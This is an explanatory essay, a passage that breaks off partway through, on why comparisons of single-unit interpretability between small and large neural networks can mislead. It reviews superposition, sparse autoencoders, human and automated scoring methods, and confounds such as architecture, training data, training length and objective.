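# Confounds when comparing unit interpretability between models of different sizes

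## What is being measured when a unit is called interpretable?

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in the middle stand for. Much of this work examines one unit at a time. A researcher picks a neuron, collects the images or passages that make its value large, and tries to describe what they have in common. This works for some neurons but not others. As networks have grown much larger, researchers have tried to find out whether the parts of a larger network are easier or harder to understand than those of a smaller one by scoring single units in models of several sizes and comparing the averages. Whether such a comparison is meaningful depends on what the score measures, which is not obvious.

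### Neurons, channels and learned features

A *unit* is whichever single element a study tests. The oldest choice is the neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and defines a neuron as one element in the middle layer of an MLP, a small network inside each transformer layer. The neuron's activation is the number that comes out after a nonlinear function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that without this function, one could scramble a layer's coordinates and unscramble them in the next layer, and the model would behave identically even though all its neurons were different. Asking whether a neuron is interpretable therefore only makes sense where something in the architecture, such as the nonlinear function, fixes the coordinates.

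Convolutional networks process images by sliding each small filter across every position. Each filter produces a map of values called a *channel*, and researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit.

Researchers who interpret a unit hope to find a *feature*, a property of the input that the model represents, such as a dog's snout or legal language. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition: a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that neurons will each represent a single feature if the network is large enough.

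Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, a neuron in the image model Inception V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, there are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so the model represents each feature as a direction spread over several neurons, and features share neurons.

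Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Storing them this way causes interference. Neighboring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when only one feature is active, the reading for each of its neighbors is cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of zero. The readings for the two features further away are cos 144°, about −0.81, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) removes those. If features seldom occur together, errors of this size do little harm. Suppose that the two dimensions were two neurons and that one arrow lay along the first neuron's axis. That neuron would have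 positive values for three of the five features, at strengths 1, 0.31 and 0.31, and a researcher who inspected it would find it polysemantic.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a single on-off neuron helps predict the next word, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each call for a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception V1 too. In Cammarata's account, faults in the architecture overloaded the late layers, and repairing them, with size and training data unchanged, made 99–100% of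 the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The dispute is unresolved and partly about definitions, since whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, as Tigges and colleagues observe.

Most researchers who accepted superposition and wanted a better unit settled on the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b) and reconstructs x as Mᵀc. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus α times the sum of the coefficients, and this second term pushes most coefficients to zero. Each row of M is one SAE feature, and the number of rows is the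 *dictionary width*. The researcher chooses this width, so a model's number of SAE features, unlike its number of neurons, depends partly on method. Bricken and colleagues, for example, decomposed one layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which weakens the case for preferring SAE features. The choice of unit is therefore open, and two studies that both report on "units" may have tested different objects.

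### Choosing between two images

Most studies test understanding of a unit by checking whether someone with an explanation of it can predict what it does on an input they have not seen. They do this because people's own sense of having understood a unit is a poor guide. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants SAE features from six image models and asked them to rate their confidence in their own descriptions. Features from DINOv2 drew the highest confidence but the lowest score when participants had to click on the part of a new image where the feature would appear.

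In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a forced-choice task for the channels of Inception V1. In the main version, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate a channel very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it very weakly. In the middle are two new photographs, the queries, one of which activates the channel strongly and the other weakly. The participant picks the query that goes with the strongly activating references, rates their confidence from one to three, and then learns the right answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

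Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were ordinary photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images optimized to activate the channel as strongly as possible. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance.

The 92% measures performance on a task that Borowski and colleagues designed to make performance as high as possible, not the share of the channel's behavior that people understand. They took the queries from the extreme ends of the channel's range, so a participant only had to tell a very strong response from a very weak one. The task did not test responses in between. Scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later used less extreme queries in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants can also choose correctly without using a concept that anyone could name. Borowski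 and colleagues admit that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and that they could not say how the participants had done it.

### Explain, simulate, score

Human participants are too slow to assess all of a language model's hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used other language models instead in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their *subject model*, the one being studied, was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the procedure. The researchers run the subject model on many text excerpts and record one neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). The *explainer*, GPT-4, receives the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, along with the activations, and writes a short description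 of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It receives the explanation and a piece of text, without the real activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The simulator is the *judge*, the role the human participant has in the forced-choice task.

The *interpretability score* is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the two, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all double the real activations still score 1.

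Most neurons scored poorly. OpenAI, which published the work, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and found that a little over 1,000, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features. Among their first few, the explanation "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no explanation.

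Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations inside the subject model with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output shifts, relative to the shift from replacing them with the neuron's average. This tests whether the explanation captures what affects the rest of the network. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

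### A score has four parts

Both procedures yield a score that people treat as a property of the unit alone. It is safer to write the score as s(u, E, J, T), a function of the unit u, the explanation method E, the judge and the judge's task J, and the test inputs T. Changing E, J or T can change the score even when the unit stays the same.

The gap between 92% and 82% for Inception V1 came entirely from E, since natural and synthetic references explained the same network. J matters at least as much. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the OpenAI project's GPT-4 explanations more strictly, by checking whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs its explanation picks out. Even the explanations given with the most confidence had high error rates. Tigges and colleagues tested their own neuron descriptions on several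 tasks. The descriptions were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that fire the neuron from random text. When the descriptions were used to simulate the neuron token by token, the simulated values recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Both figures depend on the task, so neither is the single correct measure of how interpretable those neurons are.

A small calculation shows how T affects the score. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automated explanations, discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer writes "the word stop", which is too broad, and the judge follows it faithfully, predicting 1 on every "stop" and 0 elsewhere. On a text of 100 tokens with two occurrences of "stop", both after "don't", the predictions match the activations and the score, which is the correlation between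 them, is 1. On another text of 100 tokens with four occurrences, only two of which follow "don't" or "won't", the score falls to 0.70, even though the feature, explanation and judge are the same. Bills and colleagues faced a similar choice of text and reported scores both on random excerpts and on a mixture of top-activating and random ones.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) shows that drawing test inputs only from the top of a neuron's activation range can also hide other roles it plays at lower activations. None of these input-based tests measures what a unit does to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output toward the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An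 automatically generated description of what makes this neuron fire does not mention the name.

A score for a whole model is an average of s over some population of units, so it also depends on how those units are sampled. Suppose a network has two layers, the first with 100 units, of which people can understand 80%, and the second with 900, of which they can understand 40%. A unit drawn at random from the whole network is understandable 44% of the time. If one draws a layer first and then a unit within it, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, the figure is 60%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Unless a study specifies its *target quantity*, the exact quantity it means to estimate, "the larger model is less interpretable" has no definite meaning. One possible target quantity is the share of all units in a model that people can understand from nine photographs.

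### Three ways a size comparison can mislead

Even when the target quantity is fixed, a difference in score between a large model and a small one may not be due to size.

A *confounder* is a factor that differs along with model size but isn't caused by it. Training data is the clearest example. If the small model learned from ImageNet, about a million labeled photographs, and the large one from 400 million captioned images in the LAION collection, the data might explain why the large model's units are clearer. The models' sizes didn't determine which dataset each was trained on. Zimmermann and colleagues included the same mid-sized architecture, ResNet-50, trained on each dataset.

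A *mediator* is a consequence of size that in turn changes interpretability. Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific cars. Each of these separate neurons responds to something rarer, which may make it easier to describe precisely, or harder for a participant who cannot tell one make of car from another. Because size causes this change, an analyst who compares only units that respond to equally rare things removes part of the effect of size, which is appropriate only for some questions.

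A *measurement artifact* changes a unit's interpretability score without changing the unit. Colin and colleagues reran the forced-choice task after replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. The score under these conditions is the *baseline*, and it should have been 50%. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating references still let them rule out the wrong query. Two models' scores can therefore differ by six points even when participants haven't been shown what the units respond to.

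## What have comparisons across model sizes found, and was size what varied?

Researchers had reasons to expect clearer units in larger models before anyone measured them, and Zimmermann and colleagues gave two in 2023. First, if neurons are polysemantic because a network has too few of them, features should have to share neurons less in a larger network. Second, image models trained on more data had begun to make decisions more like people's, which might mean that they rely on features people would recognize.

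The forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* discusses a graph in which models become harder to understand and then easier again. The person who drew it for a talk in about 2017 commented that it was only a vague intuition, and gave some examples. A model with no hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional models for digits or tiny photographs are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet, a bigger network for ordinary photographs, is noticeably more interpretable. But AlexNet differs from the digit models in data and architecture as well as size, so these examples can't show which of the three made the difference.

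The published measurements have the same problem in milder forms, and their results disagree. Interpretability scores showed no trend with size across nine image models, fell as size increased in early language models, and fell as accuracy increased across 835 image models. In one pair of vision transformers, the larger model did better on some measures but not on another. In language models built to be interpretable, scores rose with size.

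### Architecture

Zimmermann and colleagues gave the forced-choice task to online workers for nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With ordinary photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B, did worse than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. The team had decided beforehand that a gap of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they reported no gap that large between any two models.

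The study was careful, but it did not isolate size. Its nine models were chosen to vary in size, design, training data and robustness all at once, and no series among them grows in size while the other factors stay fixed. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B, for example, differ in their building blocks and are separated by years of changes in training practice. The closest thing to a size comparison is ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which has the same number of layers but wider ones, and this pair covers only one step in size.

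A comparison that mixes models of different designs can show no difference even when size has a real effect. In a hypothetical example, the small and large versions of an old design score 82 and 87, and the small and large versions of a newer design score 76 and 81. Size adds five points in both designs, but a researcher who tests only the small old model and the large new one compares 82 with 81 and reports that size makes no difference. If the newer design had lowered scores by ten points instead of six, the researcher would have compared 82 with 77 and reported a decline. This pattern is likely because the small models in a collection tend to be the old ones.

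Cammarata's repair of Inception V1 suggests that architecture can also matter on its own. In language models, OpenAI reported that training with different activation functions improved explanation scores.

That finding complicates OpenAI's own result on size. Bills and colleagues used their explain-simulate-score procedure on subject models of different sizes, and the scores fell as the models grew. Atkinson and Feucht say they "plummet". OpenAI's main subject model, GPT-2 XL, is tiny by present standards. OpenAI wrote that the technique works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain", but did not conclude that large models are inherently harder to interpret. If the later layers are the reason, the trend is partly an effect of depth.

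The fall was also measured in neurons specifically. In one layer, Bills and colleagues searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimized the score itself, so 0.718 overstates how well the directions can be explained. Even so, the result shows that a layer with poorly explained neurons can contain directions that are much easier to explain. A lower neuron score in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model as a whole is harder to understand.

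### Accuracy as a stand-in for size

Nine models are too few to separate size from everything that accompanies it, and human participants are too expensive to test many more. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a calculation. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses the same forced-choice task. An image-similarity model called DreamSim, which other researchers had tuned to match human judgments, compares each query with each reference. For a query q, let Δ(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability of a correct choice is then

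p = σ(k · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where q⁺ is the query that really does activate the unit strongly, q⁻ is the other query, k is a positive constant fitted to human data, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two queries resemble the references equally, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

The calculation reproduces the human results well. Average machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.98 across the models and conditions of the 2023 experiment. For single units the correlation was 0.80, and noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested 236 new participants on the units with the highest and lowest machine scores in two networks. People had not seen any of these units before. The participants found the high-scoring units easy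 and the low-scoring units hard, as predicted.

With this tool they scored over 70 million units in 835 image models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The nine-model experiment had found no such relation when the references were photographs, but a relation of this strength is easy to miss with nine models.

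Larger models are usually more accurate, but accuracy also rises with more data, longer training and better training recipes, so a decline in interpretability with accuracy does not establish a decline with size. The 835 models include more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50, trained in different ways but nearly all the same size, and any differences in accuracy among them have little to do with size. The linear correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and interpretability also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in interpretability between models, so most of that variation comes from something other than accuracy.

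Input resolution is a possible confounder, because larger models often take larger images and more detailed images might produce different units, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no trend with resolution. Architecture and training data are still confounded with accuracy, since the only training that all 835 models are known to share is at least some fine-tuning on ImageNet.

Their list of models would allow a better test, because it includes ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, each trained on ImageNet under three recipes labeled A1, A2 and A3. An analyst could compare the five sizes within one recipe, then the three recipes within one size, and see whether size or recipe changes the score more. The two smallest ResNets use a simpler kind of block than the other three, so the test wouldn't isolate size perfectly, but it would come much closer than a plot against accuracy does.

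### Training stage

In the same work, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and computed the average machine score after each one. The model's size stayed the same, so it could not have caused any change in the score. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because its units responded strongly to color. The score rose sharply to about 0.93 during the first epoch, then declined over the rest of training while accuracy kept rising.

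After one epoch, the network was still a poor classifier, yet its average interpretability was higher than that of any of the 835 finished models. The number of parameters stayed fixed throughout the run, so interpretability can fall as accuracy rises without any change in size. The decline across the 835 models could have the same explanation if the more accurate ones were simply trained further. Size may still have an effect, but this result removes the main reason for inferring one from the accuracy plot.

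Zimmermann and colleagues think interpretability scores drop during training because of the order in which a network learns. Early on, it gains most from simple detectors for colors and shapes. For instance, an image with blue in it is somewhat more likely to show a fish. People find these detectors easy to understand, but more complex ones that are harder to understand later replace them. In the team's examples, units responded to obvious visual properties after the first epoch and to less clear-cut ones after the last, which fits this account. But the team took these examples from the units whose scores had dropped most, so they illustrate the hypothesis and don't test it. The run also covers only one architecture and one training recipe.

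If the pattern is general, two models can differ in score only because one has trained for longer. Suppose that size has no effect, and that the score falls by one point whenever the length of training doubles. A researcher trains two models with the same amount of compute. The second is four times as large, so each training image takes about four times as much compute to process, and the model can train on only a quarter as many. Halving the length of training twice raises its score by two points. A plot of the two scores against size would then make larger models appear more interpretable.

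Training both models for the same number of epochs removes that difference, but larger networks often reach a given accuracy in fewer steps, so the larger model may be further into the decline in interpretability. The earlier drop is then a mediator, not a confounder. A comparison meant to help someone choose between two finished models should include the drop. To find out whether extra neurons relieve crowding, it would be better to compare the models at equal accuracy or plot the whole course of training for both.

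### Objective and data

What a model is trained to do can affect its interpretability as much as how long it trains. The nine-model experiment included an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, trained to resist small image changes designed to fool a classifier. Both have the same architecture and number of parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, when the references were synthetic images, participants did substantially better on the robust network than on the ordinary one, and better than on any other model tested this way except GoogLeNet.

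The experiment found no practically relevant difference between the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the one trained on LAION, but the two networks differ in training objective as well as data. The LAION network was trained with CLIP, a method in which the model matches images to their captions, while the ImageNet network learned to assign labels. A benefit from more data and a harm from the caption-matching objective could therefore cancel out, leaving no visible difference.

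Colin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that these factors can matter more than size. They tested six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labeled images, one small (ViT-S) and one larger (ViT-B). The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on images alone or on images with text, and all four were ViT-B scale. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

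The *localizability* score comes from the task of clicking where a feature should appear, and compares the activation at that spot with the rest of the image. A click where activation equals the image's average scores 50, and a click on the peak scores 100. All four foundation models scored significantly below the supervised ViT-B. The table compares each of the five larger models with the small supervised one, which scored 80.3.

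| Larger model | Learned from | Localizability | Difference from ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | labeled images | 86.0 | +5.7 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | −0.6 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | −0.7 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | −8.9 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | −9.3 |

The small model is the same in every row, and the large models are all of one scale. A researcher who chose the supervised ViT-B as the large model would conclude that size helps, one who chose CLIP or DINOv3 that it makes no difference, and one who chose SigLIP or DINOv2 that it does serious harm. The large models' scores span 15 points, more than twice the gap between the two supervised models.

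The table doesn't show which aspect of training is responsible. Colin and colleagues point out that models trained with and without text both fell short, so neither method alone can explain the gap, and they attribute it to foundation-style pretraining in general. That broad category covers differences in data as well as objective. They also found that models whose features respond to small, confined regions of an image scored higher. This fits the gap of almost nine points between DINOv2 and DINOv3, since DINOv3's training objective explicitly encourages such local features. With six models, though, many properties vary together, and the team acknowledges that it can't fully separate them.

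### One family at different sizes

The two supervised transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, are the only pair in that experiment that share a training approach and differ in size, and how they compare depends on the measure. ViT-B scored 5.7 points higher on localizability. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another method of locating features, ViT-B scored 4.6 points higher (73.8 versus 69.2).

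An image-and-text model also rated how well participants' written descriptions fitted the image regions that activated each feature. This plausibility score was 0.274 for ViT-S and 0.273 for ViT-B, where chance is 0.19. Across seven rating models, ViT-S led narrowly on five and ViT-B on two, which amounts to a tie. Different participants' descriptions of the same feature were somewhat more alike for ViT-B (0.519) than for ViT-S (0.493). Overall, people could point to the larger model's features more reliably and agreed slightly more about them, but did not describe them more accurately.

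Even this pair differs in more than model size. The larger model's autoencoder had 7,680 features and the smaller model's had 3,840, because the team made every dictionary ten times as wide as the layer it came from. The supervised transformers came from timm, a public library that offers several versions of both ViT-S and ViT-B with different training data and recipes, so training is also a confound unless the two versions match. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model and kept only the features that appeared in both, which left the localizability scores almost unchanged, at 80.2 and 86.4. This guards against chance variation in autoencoder training, but checking for chance variation in the transformers would require training them more than once too.

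Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, controlled size much more tightly, though in models of an unusual kind. Just before the output layer, they inserted a concept module containing over 33,000 concepts with names fixed in advance, a set of unnamed concepts that the model develops by itself, and a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. They built this module into two types of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens. For each type, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets. Every run used the same data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and every model with a concept module used the same list of names.

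They tracked four quantities:

- *Concept loss* is the model's error in detecting the named concepts in new text.
- *Independence loss* measures how far the named and unnamed concepts carry overlapping information.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of a prediction that passes through the concepts and not the remainder.
- *Concept alignment* is a rating from 1 to 5, given by another language model, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its name.

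All four quantities improved with computing power in both sorts of model. But computing power combines size and training length, so we can learn little about the effect of size from this result alone. Madsen and colleagues therefore fitted each quantity again with parameters and training tokens as separate variables. These fits explained between 62% and 94% of the variation, compared with roughly 50% to 75% for computing power alone. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, while alignment improved mainly with the number of training tokens.

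In the alignment result, the apparent effect of model size depends on what a researcher holds fixed. For the next-token models, the fitted ceiling is 4.64, and the shortfall from it is proportional to D^(−0.154), where D is the number of training tokens. The number of parameters has a negligible effect within the range tested. By this fit, if a model scores 4.00, a shortfall of 0.64, then a model four times as large trained on the same number of tokens also scores 4.00. With the same computing budget, the larger model gets about a quarter of the tokens, so its shortfall grows by a factor of 4^0.154, or 1.24, and it scores 3.85. With four times as many tokens, as developers often arrange, it scores 4.12. Both changes in score come almost entirely from the number of training tokens.

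This dependence on training is the opposite of the ResNet-50 result, where scores fell after the first epoch. The two results don't really conflict, because they measure different things. Zimmermann and colleagues scored units that nobody had designed to be understood. The concepts in Madsen and colleagues' work are named from the start, and training directly rewards the model for detecting them, keeping them separate from the unnamed ones, and passing its predictions through the module. Larger models tend to do better at whatever training rewards, so improvement on these three quantities is roughly as expected. Alignment is more informative because the training objective doesn't directly reward it.

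The concept module's share of the parameters also shrinks as the models grow, because the list of concepts stays the same. The module accounts for about 89% of all parameters at the 10-million scale and only about 4% in the final eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues note that the module's large share makes the smallest models worse at predicting text than they would otherwise be. It may also lower their interpretability measures, in which case part of the improvement with size comes only from the shrinking share.

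The team used Steerling-8B to check the trends from the smaller models. A fit based only on the smaller models' computing power predicted an alignment of 3.87 and an independence loss of 2.16. The measured alignment was 3.77, and the measured loss was 1.55, which is better than predicted. A fit with separate terms for parameters and tokens had matched the smaller models more closely, but it predicted a loss of 0.62, much better than Steerling-8B achieved. The training data also differed, because the smaller models trained only on real web text, while Steerling-8B also trained on synthetic questions and answers, academic papers, mathematics and code.

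## What happens when the larger model has more units and more features?

Suppose people can understand 300 of a small model's 1,000 units and 2,000 of a large model's 10,000. The share of understandable units is 30% in the small model and 20% in the large one, but the large model has almost seven times as many understandable units. A researcher could accurately report either a decline or an improvement, depending on whether they compared shares or counts.

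The share of readable units is the chance that someone who picks a unit at random will understand it. The count matters more to someone who wants many readable units, for instance to build a monitor from them. For someone who hopes to understand the whole model, the relevant figure is the number of unreadable units, which is 700 in the small model and 8,000 in the large one.

In real models too, the share of neurons needed can fall while the number needed rises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) studied 23 open language models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each token, the experiment kept the most strongly activated neurons and set the others to zero, to find how many a model needs to keep the rise in its prediction loss to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But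 the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other three families of ordinary (dense) models followed the same pattern. The last column of the table gives each family's average rise per doubling in nominal size.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
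| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 18% |

These figures count the neurons a model needs and don't measure how many of them anyone understands. But a person tracing one prediction through the largest Gemma model would have to read twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest, even if the neurons in both were equally clear.

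A share also depends on which units are counted in the denominator. Some large models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues found that in one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts were enough. That calculation left out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share under the same rule rose to about 18%. Someone comparing a small dense model with a large mixture of experts could get either figure for the large one.

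### The ratio of features to neurons

If superposition makes neurons hard to understand, their interpretability depends on how many features the model stores per neuron. Suppose the small model stores 2,000 features in its 1,000 neurons, a ratio of 2. If the large model stores 10,000 features in its 10,000 neurons, the ratio falls to 1 and each feature could have its own neuron. If it stores 50,000, the ratio rises to 5 and its neurons are more crowded than the small model's. The argument that features need to share neurons less in larger networks holds only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

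A model's architecture isn't enough to check this assumption, because it specifies the number of neurons but not the number of features. The number of features depends on what the model learned and on what one counts as a feature. It might also grow as fast as the number of neurons, since language contains very many rare things worth representing. Rare features cause the least interference when stored in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues illustrated with a toy network. A larger model might therefore give common features their own neurons and fill the remaining space with rarer ones. Every feature that both models represent would then be stored more cleanly in the larger model, but its average neuron could still represent as many features as the average neuron in the smaller model.

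Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on a text collection called The Pile. They listed over 100 features in advance, such as the language of a passage or the part of speech of a word. For each feature they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe works well with a small k, the model represents the feature sparsely, in few neurons.

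On average, representations became sparser as the models grew, as one would expect if extra neurons mean that fewer features have to share them. But the pattern varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, some split into finer features, and many stayed the same or seemed to appear and disappear at random.

Splitting makes the average hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) with recall R (the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects):

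F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Which model looks better can depend on whether the researcher's list contains broad features or narrow ones. Suppose a small model has one neuron that fires on all French text, while a larger model has one neuron for French nouns and another for the rest of French, and these two fire equally often. A one-neuron probe for French gets an F1 of 1 on the small model. On the larger model it has perfect precision but a recall of only one half, so its F1 is 0.67. A one-neuron probe for French nouns gives the opposite result. It gets an F1 of 1 on the larger model, but on the small model it has perfect recall and a precision of only one half, so its F1 is 0.67.

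Splitting one feature into several also inflates the count of interpretable units. In Cammarata's image networks, a small network had a single car neuron, while a larger one had many neurons for specific cars. If there are twenty of these and all are interpretable, the larger network has nineteen more interpretable units about cars. It makes finer distinctions, but its interpretable units don't necessarily cover a wider range of subjects.

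### Do wider layers have clearer units?

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for an effect of crowding within the 835 image models they had scored automatically. They sorted layers into five groups by relative width, meaning a layer's width compared with the rest of its model. For convolutional and linear layers, the average interpretability score rose with relative width, with a correlation of 0.94 across the five groups. For batch-normalization layers, which rescale the values of another layer, the correlation was only 0.41. They took the stronger result as a hint that designers could make models more interpretable by widening layers instead of adding more.

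They also warned that something else that varies with width, such as depth, could be responsible. Convolutional networks usually get wider toward the output, and scores in this survey also changed with depth, so either trend may partly reflect the other. The weak result for batch normalization is hard to explain by width alone. These layers normally have exactly as many channels as the convolutions they follow, so extra width should help both. However, the two groups of layers come from partly different models, since many transformers have linear layers and no batch normalization.

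Doubling the width of every layer in a network leaves each layer's relative width unchanged. The trend with relative width is therefore between wide and narrow layers of the same network, and it doesn't imply that a wider network would score higher than a narrower one. In the nine-model experiment, ResNet-50 and the wider WideResNet-50 showed no practically important difference.

### The low-scoring tail

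The average scores of the 835 models ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues found that most of this difference came from the worst units, while the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. In the models with the most varied scores, the units formed two clusters. One resembled the units of a typical model, and the other scored just above 0.5, the score for guessing.

A tail of unclear units can lower a model's average without changing its median. If clear units score 0.90 and unclear ones 0.55, a model with 5% unclear units averages 0.88 and one with 25% averages 0.81. That difference is more than half the range across all 835 models, yet the median unit scores 0.90 in both. A researcher could set aside the unclear quarter of the second model's units and work with the rest. If every unit scored 0.81 instead, the average would be the same, but no unit would be fully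 clear or hopelessly unclear.

Suppose 5% of the units in a 1,000-unit model are unclear, compared with 25% in a model ten times as large. The small model has 950 clear units, while the large one has 7,500 clear units and 2,500 unclear ones. The large model's average interpretability score is lower, but it may contain a counterpart of every clear unit in the small model. Because the average can't distinguish between a loss of clarity in those counterparts and the addition of new, unclear units, studies of model size should report the full distribution of scores and the number of units it covers.

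### Neurons against dictionaries

Researchers often blame superposition for the low-scoring tail. If they are right and models differ in how much superposition they have, testing neurons partly measures how features are spread over neurons rather than how understandable the features are. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. In three experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 answers in a version of the forced-choice task. Some saw neurons, and others saw units from a learned dictionary.

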